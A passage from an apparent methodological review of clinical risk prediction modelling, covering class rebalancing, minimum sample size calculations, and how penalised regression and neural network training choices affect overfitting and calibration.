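Separation explains this. Once every training case is on the correct side, its loss is near zero, and multiplying that loss by 256 changes little. This does not make class weights safe for small datasets. A network that has separated its training patients gives probabilities that are too extreme whatever the class weights are, and if regularisation prevents separation, the class weights will push the risks up. Both studies also looked at which class the network chose rather than at its probabilities, and they used images and text instead of patient records. The diabetes network is more direct evidence about risks in a clinical table, and its predictions shifted by nearly the full offset, but it was trained on a quarter of a million people.

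### The case for rebalancing

Some evidence favours rebalancing. The largest comparison is a 2019 benchmark by Kovács, which Intharah and colleagues review. It covers 104 datasets and four types of model, including a small neural network. On average, SMOTE improved ranking for all four model types. The AUC rose from 0.857 to 0.900 for support vector machines and from 0.812 to 0.881 for single decision trees. Moving the cut-off cannot explain these gains, because the AUC does not depend on a cut-off.

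Reported gains from rebalancing may depend more on the model used than on rebalancing itself. Carriero and colleagues found that, at an event rate of 2%, undersampling raised the median AUC of support vector machines from 0.71 to 0.84. But plain logistic regression had the same AUC on the original data. Intharah and colleagues benchmarked random forests and gradient boosting, which are stronger models, and found no difference in AUC between SMOTE and no rebalancing.

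Liu takes a more moderate view, arguing that SMOTE's better ranking is usually worth the slightly worse calibration. Averaged over the five datasets, SMOTE increased the AUC of tree-based models from 0.850 to 0.867 and the ECE only from 0.052 to 0.061. Undersampling was much worse, with an ECE of 0.186. Recalibrating the SMOTE models lowered their ECE to 0.021, but their AUC fell to 0.848, slightly below the original 0.850, partly because recalibration used 30% of the training data. Liu did not recalibrate the models trained on the original data, so the comparison does not show that SMOTE followed by recalibration is better than recalibration alone.

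Andersen and colleagues found one clear exception in their ten datasets. Undersampling raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 for a random forest that predicted low blood glucose. That dataset had more than 3.6 million measurements, so enough remained to train the model after undersampling removed most of them. The Brier score still worsened from 0.016 to 0.118.

Some of the gains in published studies are not real. Intharah and colleagues estimate that in 37% of applications of SMOTE, which adds synthetic patients to balance a dataset, researchers rebalance the whole dataset before setting test patients aside. Synthetic patients in the training set can then be near-copies of patients in the test set. Intharah and colleagues cite a review of more than 20 studies that reported near-perfect predictions of preterm birth. Performance fell sharply when the reviewers split the data before rebalancing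 it.

Modellers have one practical reason to rebalance the data when training neural networks. The networks usually train on small batches of patients, and with an event rate of 1%, about 72% of batches of 32 patients contain no events. Balancing the batches ensures that the network has events to learn from at every step.

Modellers who rebalance for this reason can remove the offset afterwards by subtracting the same constant from every logit. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues derived such a correction for random undersampling and oversampling in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*. In their simulations and data from a large stroke trial, it generally made calibration much better and left the AUC unchanged. Liu found that subtracting the constant does not work for SMOTE, because interpolation changes the characteristics of patients with the outcome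 as well as their number. Models trained with SMOTE need recalibration on real patients, and in a small dataset this leaves even fewer events for training.

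## How many patients does a risk model need?

The number of patients needed depends on how many parameters the model has, how common the outcome is, how strongly the predictors relate to it, and how accurate the predicted risks have to be. For a long time researchers relied on a rule of ten events per variable, which ignored the last two factors.

### Ten events per variable

The ten-events-per-variable rule requires at least ten patients with the outcome for each candidate predictor. A model with ten candidate predictors therefore needs at least 100 patients with the outcome, or 1,000 patients in all if the event rate is 10%. The rule goes back to simulations that Peduzzi and colleagues published in 1996.

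The rule of ten events per variable is easy to misapply. The reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* explains that researchers should count parameters, not variables, because a predictor with several categories or a curved effect needs more than one parameter. In *Prehabilitative parenteral nutrition and surgery-related muscle loss*, a study of patients having major stomach or oesophageal surgery, the researchers made a bigger mistake, which they acknowledge, by planning for ten patients per variable instead of ten events. Only 18 of their 115 patients had the outcome, so their model with six predictors had three events per predictor.

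The rule has weak foundations even when researchers apply it correctly. Jinks, Royston and Parmar (2015), in *Discrimination-based sample size calculations for multivariable prognostic models for time-to-event data*, point out that such rules are based on the accuracy of the regression weights and their confidence intervals, which are not the main concern in prediction. Even for the weights, only one of three earlier simulation studies supported a minimum of ten events per variable, according to van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016) in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*. Their own simulations showed that the total number of patients also matters. Ogundimu, Altman and Collins (2016), in *Adequate sample size for developing prediction models*, resampled more than 2 million general practice records and concluded that adequate sample size is not simply related to events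 per variable.

### Three criteria for a minimum

In 2019 Riley and colleagues published a replacement that starts from the predictions. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, summarise its three criteria, and Tsegaye, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Larger sample sizes are needed when developing a clinical prediction model*, give the usual thresholds:

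- The 95% confidence interval for the average risk reaches no more than 5 percentage points to either side.
- The expected shrinkage is at least 0.9, so the calibration slope in new patients should average about 0.9 or more.
- Nagelkerke's R², a measure of fit between 0 and 1, is at most 0.05 too high in the development data.

The researcher calculates a sample size for each criterion and takes the largest. The result covers only the patients used for training, so a test set needs its own calculation.

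For the average risk, the formula is the standard one for a proportion:

n = (1.96/0.05)² × π(1 − π)

This gives 139 patients at an event rate of 10% and 385 at 50%.

The shrinkage criterion usually requires the most patients. Its formula follows from the heuristic shrinkage factor, s = (χ² − p)/χ². For s to equal a target S, the model needs a χ² of p/(1 − S). With ten parameters and a target of 0.9 that is 100, of which about 10 is noise. How many patients it takes to reach 100 depends on how informative the predictors are, and the Cox-Snell R² expresses this:

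R² = 1 − e^(−χ²/n)

An overfitted model's R² is too high in its own development data. If R² stands for the value the researcher expects in new patients, the value in the development data will be about R²/S. Putting that into the equation and solving for n gives

n = p / ((S − 1) ln(1 − R²/S))

With p = 10, R² = 0.1 and S = 0.9, R²/S is 0.111 and ln(1 − R²/S) is −0.1178. The minimum is 10/(0.1 × 0.1178), or about 850 patients. If the predictors were half as informative, with an R² of 0.05, the minimum would be about 1,750.

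The optimism criterion uses the same formula but sets S to R²/(R² + 0.05 × R²max), where R²max is the highest Cox-Snell R² possible at the event rate. R²max is 0.48 when 10% of patients have the outcome. In the example, S is 0.81 and the minimum is about 390 patients. This criterion requires more patients than the shrinkage criterion only when R² is more than 45% of R²max.

At an event rate of 10%, the model needs 850 patients with 85 events, or 8.5 events per parameter. At an event rate of 30% and the same R², the 850 patients would have 255 events, or 25.5 per parameter, so no fixed number of events per variable could be right in both cases.

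The free software *pmsampsize* does these calculations and accepts an expected AUC in place of R². The table gives results from Riley and colleagues, from Tsegaye and colleagues, and from Legha, Ensor and colleagues. In *Sequential sample size calculations and learning curves safeguard the robust development* (2025), the last group planned a model for acute kidney injury in intensive care.

| Outcome | Parameters | Event rate | Expected AUC | Minimum patients | Events per parameter |
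|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot ulcer in diabetes | 3 | 5.9% | 0.77 | 453 | 9 |
| Acute kidney injury | 6 | 17.3% | 0.78 | 342 | 10 |
| Acute kidney injury | 6 | 17.3% | 0.67 | 994 | 29 |
| Acute kidney injury | 6 | 17.3% | 0.60 | 2,931 | 85 |
| Lung cancer | 49 | 5% | 0.68 | 21,586 | 22 |

The three rows for kidney injury differ only in the expected AUC. A lower AUC means weaker predictors, so each patient adds less signal and it takes many more patients to outweigh the noise from estimating six parameters. The lung cancer model has 37 candidate predictors but 49 parameters, because seven predictors have three categories and five have curved effects, and each of these 12 needs one extra parameter.

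Researchers who work with existing records cannot choose n, but they can rearrange the formula to find how many parameters their data will support. When the expected R² is unknown, the recommended assumption is 15% of its maximum. For a dataset of 1,000 patients with 30 deaths, this gives an R² of about 0.035, and the data will support four parameters.

### Why neural networks need more

These formulas assume an unpenalized logistic regression with the correct form. A neural network has to learn everything the regression learns, and must also learn from the same patients whether there are nonlinear effects and interactions. Tsegaye and colleagues therefore treat the minimum sample size for regression as a lower bound for machine learning.

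If p is set to the number of weights, the formula gives about 24,000 patients for a network with 281 weights and an R² of 0.1. This is probably too many, because the network's effective number of parameters is lower than 281.

Researchers have trained models on larger and larger samples to see where performance levels off. In *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014) did this with artificial databases built from three groups of patients with head and neck cancer or head injuries. Neural networks and random forests needed more than 200 events per variable for their AUC to come within 0.01 of its value on the full data, but logistic regression needed far fewer. With ten predictors and an event rate of 10%, 200 events per variable means 20,000 patients.

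Silvey and Liu (2024), in *Sample Size Requirements for Popular Classification Algorithms in Tabular Clinical Data*, repeated the exercise on 16 public datasets with between 70,000 and 1,000,000 patients each. They drew ten random subsets at each of several sizes, mostly from 500 to 50,000 patients. In each subset they trained the model on four-fifths of the patients and measured its AUC on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every fifth had been tested. They then fitted a curve to the average AUCs and used it to estimate the size at which each method came within 0.02 of its AUC on the full dataset. The neural network was small, with one hidden layer of 20 units.

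| Method | Median patients needed | Range across datasets | Average events per variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 696 | 204 to 6,798 | 11 |
| Random forest | 3,404 | 250 to 140,499 | 231 |
| XGBoost | 9,960 | 960 to 65,556 | 205 |
| Neural network | 12,298 | 1,824 to 180,835 | 342 |

Each method had a different target, which complicates the comparison. Logistic regression levelled off early partly because it had less to learn, and its AUC on the full data was on average 0.028 below that of XGBoost. A network can overtake the regression well before its own AUC levels off, but in 10 of the 16 datasets its full-data AUC was either below the regression's or less than 0.02 above it. In those datasets, a network that had only just met Silvey and Liu's target would have ranked patients no better than a regression trained on all the data. In the datasets where XGBoost beat logistic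 regression by 0.05 or more, the network needed about seven times as many patients as in the others. Such a gap suggests strong nonlinear effects or interactions, and a network is most useful on data that have them.

The order of the methods is more reliable than the exact medians. Eight of the 16 datasets consist of artificial patients that a program generated from smaller real datasets. Silvey and Liu left most settings at the software's defaults. They also trained the network for ten passes through the data at every sample size, so in small samples it may have had too little training as well as too little data.

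The most important limitation is that they measured only the AUC. They advise researchers to collect samples in which half of the patients have the outcome, since balanced data reduced the number needed for all four methods. But a sample balanced by design shifts the average risk, as undersampling does, so the model will be poorly calibrated unless the modeller corrects the risks afterwards. Good calibration can also require more patients than good ranking. In the kidney injury data, Legha and colleagues found that 900 patients were enough for the AUC in the development data to be at most 0.02 too high, but the calibration slope did not reach 0.9 until there were 1,100.

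### Planning by simulation

Researchers who want to use a flexible model can estimate the sample size by simulating the whole project before they collect any data. Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, describe ten steps, which come down to these:

1. Choose the candidate predictors and find a dataset, real or synthetic, with realistic combinations of their values.
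2. Write down a reference model to serve as the truth. This is normally a logistic regression based on earlier research. If there is none, the researcher supplies an event rate, an AUC and the relative weights of the predictors, and software finds an equation that fits them.
3. Use the reference model to simulate outcomes for a target population of about 100,000 people.
4. Simulate a development sample of n patients, build the model exactly as planned, including any tuning or rebalancing, and test it on the target population.
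5. Repeat the previous step about 1,000 times, then try other values of n.

The 1,000 models show how much performance varies between samples of the same size. This matters because a research team builds only one model, and its performance may be far from the average. Riley and colleagues applied the method to complications of pre-eclampsia, a pregnancy disorder, using a model with ten parameters and an event rate of 68%. The standard formula gives a minimum of 456 patients. With that many, unpenalised logistic regression had an average calibration slope of 0.89, close to the target of 0.9, but only 36% of the 1,000 models had a slope between 0.9 and 1.1.

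For this reason, the newer methods let researchers set an assurance target, which is a high probability that a single model will be good enough. A penalised regression needed about 1,000 patients for a 90% chance of a slope between 0.85 and 1.15. In *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) built the same idea into a software package, *pmsims*, which by default looks for the smallest sample that gives an 80% chance of success. To reduce computing time, it fits a curve to the simulated results and runs most new simulations near the likely sample size.

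This flexibility requires more assumptions. Shamsutdinova and colleagues applied eight methods to three planned models. For one with ten predictors and an event rate of 6.3%, the estimated sample size for logistic regression ranged from about 200 to 6,000 patients. The methods' different targets explain some of this spread, but two packages that both aimed for a calibration slope of 0.9 with assurance still gave 940 and 3,510. On average, machine learning models needed 5 to 10 times as many patients as regression.

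The choice of reference model also affects which method looks best. If the reference model is a plain logistic regression, as in the pre-eclampsia example, the simulated data contain no nonlinear effects or interactions, so a flexible model's extra flexibility can only hurt its performance. Researchers who expect such effects should include them in the reference model.

### Planning for individual patients

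A sample can satisfy the three criteria and still leave individual risks very uncertain. In their 2025 article, Riley and colleagues give a quick way to estimate by how much. In logistic regression, the variance of a patient's predicted logit is v/n, where v depends on the patient's predictor values and on the reference model but not on the sample size. The 95% interval for the patient's logit is therefore

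logit(p) ± 1.96 × √(v/n)

The software calculates v once for every patient in a real or simulated dataset, and the researcher can then try different values of n. Because the interval's width depends on the square root of n, halving the width requires four times as many patients.

For a kidney injury model with nine parameters, the three criteria give a minimum of 511 patients. With that many, a patient with a true risk of 20% would typically have an uncertainty interval from about 10% to 40%. The researchers had 20,413 patients, which cut the average interval width from 17 percentage points to under 3.

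Whether wide intervals matter depends on the treatment threshold. In the foot ulcer example, keeping every interval within 10 percentage points would take 9,126 patients instead of 453. Most of that increase is needed for patients with a risk of about 49%, whose interval runs from 28% to 70% with a sample of 453. If doctors offer preventive treatment at a threshold of 6%, that whole interval lies above it, so the uncertainty would not change these patients' treatment, and Riley and colleagues consider 453 patients enough. At a threshold of 20%, the patients of most concern have a risk of 13%, and narrowing their interval to 15 points would take about 1,220 patients.

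A sample that is large enough overall can still be too small for some groups of patients. When Riley and colleagues added ethnicity to the kidney injury model, the minimum sample size rose to 795 patients. With that sample, the average interval would be 13 points wide for white patients and 35 points wide for Asian patients, who made up only 2% of the data.

### Adjusting the target during recruitment

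All of these calculations can go wrong if the expected AUC is wrong. For their kidney injury model, Legha and colleagues took an expected AUC of 0.78 from an earlier study and calculated a minimum of 342 patients. The AUC in their data turned out to be 0.67.

One proposal is to check the sample size during recruitment. After every 100 patients, researchers rebuild the model, estimate its performance by resampling the patients they have so far, and stop once the model meets a preset target at two checks in a row. Legha and colleagues simulated this by adding patients from an existing database in random order. The estimated calibration slope was 0.51 with 100 patients and 0.78 with 300, which was close to the planned total. It took 1,100 patients to reach 0.9 and about 1,800 to meet their targets for the stability of individual risk estimates. The method can also reduce the number of patients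 recruited. If they had started from a pessimistic AUC of 0.60, they would have planned for 2,931 patients but could have stopped at 1,100.

The approach suits studies that recruit new patients and have outcomes within days or weeks. For a ten-year risk, researchers would have to wait a decade for the first check. Legha and colleagues tested it only with forms of logistic regression.

### What published studies do

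Few researchers make any such calculation. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2025) write in *Importance of sample size on the quality and utility* that most studies of medical AI give no reason for their sample size. Tsegaye and colleagues reviewed 36 studies, published in December 2022, that built cancer models with machine learning. One study justified its sample size, using a learning curve. Random forests were the most common method, and three studies trained a neural network.

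Only 17 studies reported enough information to calculate the regression minimum. Five met it, three had enough patients only to estimate the average risk, and nine met none of the criteria. The median shortfall was 302 events. Tsegaye and colleagues had to calculate the minimum from the AUCs that the studies reported, which may be too high, so the real shortfall could be larger. When they instead assumed an R² of 15% of the maximum, only three studies met the minimum.

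Many teams trained their models on only part of an already small dataset. Twenty-five of the 36 set aside a random part of their data for testing, typically a quarter. Seventeen dropped patients with missing values, and the six that reported how many had excluded 69% of their patients in total. Seven studies listed cross-validation among their defences against overfitting, but cross-validation measures a model's performance without changing the model.

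### Do regularisation and pretraining remove the minimum?

The formulas assume unpenalised regression, so they may not apply to a model with a strong penalty on its weights, or to one pretrained on other tables. In the simulated suicide data of Minus and colleagues, a penalty made the ranking much better with no extra patients. The pre-eclampsia simulations are a more direct test, because Riley and colleagues also ran them with 75 patients, a sixth of the minimum. In the table, ridge and lasso are regressions with different kinds of penalty.

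| Method | Slope with 75 patients: average (95% range) | Slope with 456 patients: average (95% range) | Slope between 0.9 and 1.1: 75 patients | Slope between 0.9 and 1.1: 456 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised regression | 0.45 (0.17 to 0.83) | 0.89 (0.69 to 1.14) | 1% | 36% |
| Ridge | 1.80 (0.34 to 7.15) | 1.10 (0.82 to 1.50) | 15% | 45% |
| Lasso | 0.95 (0 to 3.18) | 0.99 (0.76 to 1.33) | 13% | 53% |
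| Random forest, shallow trees | 0.97 (0.60 to 1.42) | 1.63 (1.26 to 2.09) | 40% | 0% |
| Random forest, deep trees | 0.56 (0.33 to 0.75) | 0.62 (0.54 to 0.71) | 0% | 0% |
| Boosted deep trees | 0.18 (0.07 to 0.24) | 0.22 (0.19 to 0.25) | 0% | 0% |

On average, the lasso and the shallow forest were almost perfectly calibrated with 75 patients. But a lasso model from a single sample could have a calibration slope anywhere from 0 to 3, because the modeller has to choose the penalty strength using the same 75 patients, and some samples lead to far too little shrinkage and others to far too much. The shallow forest varied less, but its good average was a coincidence. Its trees were too simple, which pulls predicted risks towards the event rate, and with 75 patients this cancelled the overfitting. With 456 patients there was less overfitting to cancel, and every forest was underconfident. The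 boosted trees were 15 levels deep, an extreme setting, and six times as many patients hardly helped them.

A penalty also does little to stabilize individual risk estimates. Legha and colleagues needed about 1,800 patients to meet their targets both with the lasso and without a penalty, and between 1,500 and 1,700 with two simpler forms of shrinkage.

Pretraining might reduce the number of patients a network needs to learn the typical shapes of effects. But the event rate must still be estimated from the study's patients or from other knowledge of the same population. With 30 deaths among 1,000 patients, the 95% interval for the average risk runs from about 2% to 4%, whatever the model. Riley and colleagues tested no neural or pretrained models, so their results do not show how much pretraining might lower the minimum number of patients, and even 3,000 are often too few for good calibration.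 However, their simulation method works with any model, so a team that expects 200 patients to be enough for a pretrained network can test this before recruiting anyone.

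## Which training choices reduce overfitting?

Modellers can reduce overfitting by giving a model fewer predictors, by adding a penalty that keeps its weights small, or by changing how a neural network trains. For regression, there is good evidence that penalties bring the calibration slope closer to 1 on average, but the modeller has to estimate the penalty's strength from the same few patients, and the estimate is often far off. Neural networks have further methods, several borrowed from image recognition. Two of these, label smoothing and focal loss, distort predicted risks even when data are plentiful.

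### Fewer predictors, chosen in advance

Leaving out a predictor fixes its weight at zero, so that weight can't fit noise. To get the full benefit, the modeller has to choose which predictors to leave out before looking at how they relate to the outcome in the development sample. Backward elimination uses those relationships to make the choice. It starts with all the candidates and repeatedly drops the one with the weakest statistical evidence, so it keeps predictors that look strong by chance and gives them weights that are too large.

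Backward elimination did little to reduce overfitting when Pavlou and colleagues used it to predict which mechanical heart valves would fail. Their data covered 3,118 patients but only 56 failures, and the full model had ten parameters. Standard regression had a calibration slope of 0.76, compared with 0.77 for backward elimination, which dropped only the patient's sex. *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* also found that backward elimination overfitted about as much as regression with every predictor, in simulations based on 128 cancer patients with 25 events.

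Useless predictors make a model's predictions worse even when the model has a penalty. In *To tune or not to tune*, Šinkovec, Heinze and colleagues (2021) found this in simulations even with an ideal penalty, set using every patient's true risk. They advise using medical knowledge to remove such predictors before fitting, while keeping those that plausibly matter.

### Ridge and lasso

Penalised regression adds a second term to the cross-entropy loss:

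loss = Σ −log(qᵢ) + λ Σ βⱼ²

The first sum runs over the patients, and qᵢ is the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. The second runs over the weights but omits the constant, so that the average predicted risk still equals the event rate. A larger λ means a stronger penalty. Penalising βⱼ² gives ridge regression. The lasso penalises |βⱼ| instead, which can set weights to exactly zero and so remove predictors. Because the penalty depends on the units of measurement, modellers first put all predictors on the same scale.

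Suppose a sample has 20 patients and one predictor, coded +1 or −1. The outcome occurs in 8 of the 10 patients with +1 and in 2 of the 10 with −1.

| Method | Weight | Predicted risks |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.39 | 80% and 20% |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 0.90 | 71% and 29% |
| Ridge, λ = 10 | 0.24 | 56% and 44% |
| Lasso, λ = 1 | 1.10 | 75% and 25% |
| Lasso, λ = 6 | 0 | 50% and 50% |
| Ridge, λ = 1, ten times as many patients | 1.31 | 79% and 21% |

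The last row shows that a fixed penalty matters less as the data grow. A penalty also solves the problem of separation. If all ten patients with +1 had the outcome and none of the others did, the unpenalised weight would grow without limit, but ridge with λ = 1 would stop it at 1.63, giving predicted risks of 84% and 16% for the two groups.

In the heart valve data, both penalties reduced overfitting. Standard regression predicted an 18% risk of valve failure for a 20-year-old woman with a large valve, compared with 12% for ridge and 15% for the lasso. The calibration slope rose from 0.76 to 1.01 with ridge and 0.94 with the lasso, while the AUC stayed at 0.80. Although the penalties are meant to shrink weights, ridge raised the weight for a valve from a batch with known fractures from 0.59 to 0.69. This can happen when predictors are correlated and one takes over part of another's effect.

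The penalty stops the weights short of the best fit to the training patients, so the slope in those patients is always above 1, whether or not the penalty is too strong. It is about 1.5 for ridge with λ = 1 in the 20-patient example. Only new patients can show whether the model is underconfident. *Shrinkage invalidates the Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (2026) reports a slope of 2.43 for a penalised model of glaucoma and attributes the whole deviation from 1 to the penalty.

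### Firth's penalty

Firth designed his penalty to remove a bias that makes regression weights too large in small samples. The penalty has no λ to choose. It adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the Fisher information to the log-likelihood. With a single yes-or-no predictor, this is the same as adding half a patient to each of the four combinations of predictor and outcome.

These extra half-patients have an event rate of 50%, so they raise the average predicted risk when the outcome is rare. *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with 105 patients, in which the outcome occurred in 5 of the 100 without a risk factor and in 1 of the 5 with it.

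| Method | Risk without the factor | Risk with the factor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regression | 5.0% | 20.0% | 5.7% |
| Firth | 5.4% | 25.0% | 6.4% |
| FLIC | 4.9% | 22.8% | 5.7% |

FLIC (Firth's logistic regression with intercept correction) keeps Firth's weights but re-estimates the intercept so that the average predicted risk equals the event rate. The correction matters most when there are few events and many parameters. With 30 deaths among 1,000 patients and ten parameters, a rough formula from Puhr and colleagues gives an average predicted risk of 3.5% for Firth's method, compared with the actual death rate of 3%.

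### Estimating the penalty from the same patients

Modellers usually choose λ by cross-validation. They split the sample into, say, ten parts, fit the model to nine of them with many values of λ, and measure the loss on the tenth. After each part has had its turn, they pick the λ with the lowest total loss. (An honest test of the finished model needs another layer of splitting around this one.)

Šinkovec and colleagues show how fragile choosing λ by cross-validation can be, using two samples of 100 patients that differ in one patient's outcome. In both samples, 9 of the 80 patients with a risk factor had the outcome. Among the 20 without the risk factor, none had the outcome in the first sample and one did in the second. With λ allowed to range from 0.000001 to 100, leave-one-out cross-validation chose the smallest value for the first sample and the largest for the second.

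In the first sample, an unpenalised model correctly predicts a 0% risk for every patient without the risk factor, so a penalty only increases the loss for those patients. In the second sample, leaving out the one patient with the outcome leaves 19 without it. The unpenalised model then predicts a 0% risk for the patient left out, which makes the loss infinite, and heavy shrinkage is the best way to reduce it. The true weight in the process that generated the samples was 1. The tuned model gave no meaningful estimate for the first sample and 0.06 for the second, while Firth's penalty gave 1.7 and 0.55.

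### Shrinkage helps least where it is needed most

Van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues (2020), in *Regression shrinkage methods for clinical prediction models do not guarantee improved performance*, tested how shrinkage performs in individual samples as well as on average. They simulated 60 scenarios with 3 to 50 events per variable, event rates of 10% or 50%, and five or ten predictors. In a third of the scenarios, some of the predictors were useless. They drew 1,000 samples for each scenario and tested every model on a million new patients. Sample sizes ranged from 30 to 5,000 patients, depending on the scenario.

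All the methods brought the median slope closer to 1 overall, although ridge tended to overshoot when there were few events. But slopes usually varied more from sample to sample with shrinkage than without it, except with Firth's penalty. The table combines both kinds of error for scenarios with five predictors and an event rate of 50%. It gives the typical distance of the slope from 1 on a logarithmic scale, where 0 is perfect and 0.69 means the slope is off by a factor of two.

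| Method | 30 patients | 50 patients | 100 patients | 200 patients | 500 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 1.25 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Ridge | 2.23 | 1.39 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Lasso | 4.05 | 2.91 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Bootstrap shrinkage | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Firth with corrected constant | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Bootstrap shrinkage multiplies all the weights by one factor. To find the factor, the modeller refits the model to random resamples of the patients, measures each refitted model's calibration slope in the original sample, and averages the slopes. Every shrinkage method did slightly better than no shrinkage with 100 patients or more, but ridge and the lasso did much worse than no shrinkage with 30 or 50.

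The shrinkage the methods applied was usually negatively correlated with the shrinkage each sample needed. When chance makes a predictor look too strong, it looks strong in every part of the sample, so cross-validation selects a weak penalty. If chance makes the predictor look too weak, cross-validation selects a strong penalty, which further shrinks weights that are already too small. Firth's penalty was the exception, but it shrinks the weights only a little.

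Van Calster and colleagues also describe a real case in which shrinkage would have worsened calibration. A model for ovarian cancer had 3.7 events per variable and 52 candidate parameters, which would normally lead to overfitting. But its calibration slope in 312 other patients was 1.09, and the standard shrinkage formula would have raised it to 1.22, further from the ideal of 1. Only 75 of those patients had cancer, so either slope could be quite inaccurate.

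Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021) reached the same conclusion with a different design in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*. They simulated samples of 100 to 1,000 patients with 5 real and 15 useless predictors, drew 500 samples of each size, and tested the models on 5,000 new patients. In the smallest samples, the slopes from some methods ranged from about 0 to 5. They also measured the uncertainty in the shrinkage factor on real data, using a model that predicts blood pressure from seven predictors. The estimated factor was 0.94 (95% interval 0.77 to 1.18) with 262 patients and 0.78 (0.43 to 1.21) with 50. The interval for 50 patients was wide enough to be consistent with either halving the weights or leaving them alone.

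### Steadier ways to set the penalty

Fixing the penalty before seeing the data can reduce this uncertainty. A ridge penalty is equivalent to assuming that the true weights follow a normal distribution around zero. Setting λ = 1 in the formula above amounts to assuming a 95% chance that a one-standard-deviation increase in a predictor multiplies the odds of the outcome by between 1/4 and 4. Šinkovec and colleagues tested this penalty in 72 scenarios with 100 to 500 patients. The resulting models had calibration slopes that varied much less than those of tuned ridge models and were generally close to 1 when the predictors were strong. When the predictors were weaker or some were useless, the models were still overconfident because the fixed penalty was too mild.

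Another approach is to choose the penalty strength, λ, more accurately. Ten-fold cross-validation chooses λ using models trained on 90% of the patients, and smaller samples need stronger penalties, so the chosen λ tends to be too large for the full sample. In *Penalized Regression Methods With Modified Cross‐Validation and Bootstrap Tuning*, Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2024) resample the patients with replacement before cross-validation to create a dataset one-ninth larger than the original, so each training set is as large as the original sample. They repeat this 100 times and use the λ with the lowest average loss. The larger training sets may not fully explain the improvement, because leave-one-out cross-validation also trains on nearly the full sample but still chose larger penalties. Resampling also puts copies of some patients in both the training and test sets, which probably favours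 weaker penalties too.

In the main simulation, the usual minimum sample size for a model with 12 predictors was 900 patients. With 900 patients, 46% of unpenalised models had a calibration slope between 0.9 and 1.1, compared with about 65% of models fitted using ridge or the lasso with the new tuning. Plain bootstrap shrinkage did equally well. With 680 patients, the figures were 35% for unpenalised models and 53% for ridge and the lasso.

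This study also shows that the best penalty for ranking patients by risk may not be the best for calibration. In data on 16,679 heart valve operations, ordinary ridge had a slightly higher AUC than ridge with the new tuning, but its calibration slope was further from 1. Similarly, in Van Calster and colleagues' simulations with correlated predictors, ridge had some of the highest AUCs, but with few events per variable its predicted risks were too close to the event rate.

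Researchers have disagreed about whether shrinkage allows smaller samples. In 2015 Pavlou and colleagues recommended considering penalised regression when there are fewer than ten events per variable, and an earlier study suggested 2.5 might be enough. Van Calster and colleagues say their results do not support such low numbers with any method. Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025), in *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*, now take a similar view. For a model with six predictors and a sample large enough for a typical calibration slope of 0.9, shrinkage raised the chance of a slope between 0.85 and 1.15 only from 60% to 65%. It helped more with ten predictors, reducing the sample needed for an 80% chance from 2,460 patients to about 2,000. They advise planning the sample as if shrinkage would not be used, then using it anyway unless the model has very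 few predictors.

### Weight decay, early stopping and dropout

Weight decay is the ridge penalty applied to a neural network. At each training step it multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1, so a weight stays large only if updates from the data keep enlarging it. A diagnosis code that only three patients have contributes little to these updates, so its weights stay small. Common software also penalises the network's constant (bias) terms unless the modeller excludes them. When the outcome is rare, this raises the average predicted risk towards 50%.

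Early stopping limits how large the weights grow by limiting the training time. A network usually starts with small random weights, so its first predictions are similar for every patient, and they spread out as training continues. The modeller sets some patients aside and stops training when the cross-entropy loss on them no longer falls. Accuracy is a worse guide because it can stay the same while the predicted probabilities get worse. The stopping time is another setting that the modeller has to estimate from few events. If 30 of 1,000 patients died and the modeller sets aside a fifth of the patients, the estimate depends on about six deaths.

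Dropout switches off a random share of the hidden units at each training step and scales up the rest, but all the units are active when the network makes predictions. Because any unit may be missing during training, the network cannot rely on a precise combination of a few large weights. But dropout does not necessarily prevent separation. In the experiments with cats and dogs described earlier, separation removed the effect of class weights, and dropout did not restore it.

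The ridge results are a reason for caution about all three methods, since the modeller must choose how strongly to apply each one. Neither Van Calster and colleagues nor Riley and colleagues tested neural networks, so the results do not show how large the problem is for them.

### Label smoothing and focal loss

Label smoothing and focal loss change what the network learns to predict. Both come from image recognition, where the usual aim is to choose the right class.

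Label smoothing replaces the outcomes 1 and 0 with less extreme values, such as 0.95 and 0.05 for a smoothing of 0.1. This keeps the weights from growing without limit, because a prediction of 99.9% now has a higher loss than one of 95%. But the network learns the average of the smoothed outcomes, so a group with true risk p gets a prediction of 0.9p + 0.05.

Focal loss multiplies each patient's loss by (1 − q)^γ, where q is again the probability given to the outcome that occurred. With the common setting γ = 2, a patient whose outcome was given a probability of 90% contributes a hundredth of the usual loss. Making good predictions more extreme therefore reduces the loss little. The table shows the prediction that minimises each loss when data are unlimited.

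| True risk | Label smoothing of 0.1 | Focal loss, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 15% |
| 3% | 8% | 22% |
| 10% | 14% | 31% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 86% | 69% |

Neither method changes the order of the risks in this ideal case, so the AUC would not reveal the problem. If doctors treated everyone with a predicted risk of 5% or more, they would treat every patient if they used the model with label smoothing. Smoothing towards the event rate instead of 50% would keep the average risk correct, though the individual risks would still be too close together.

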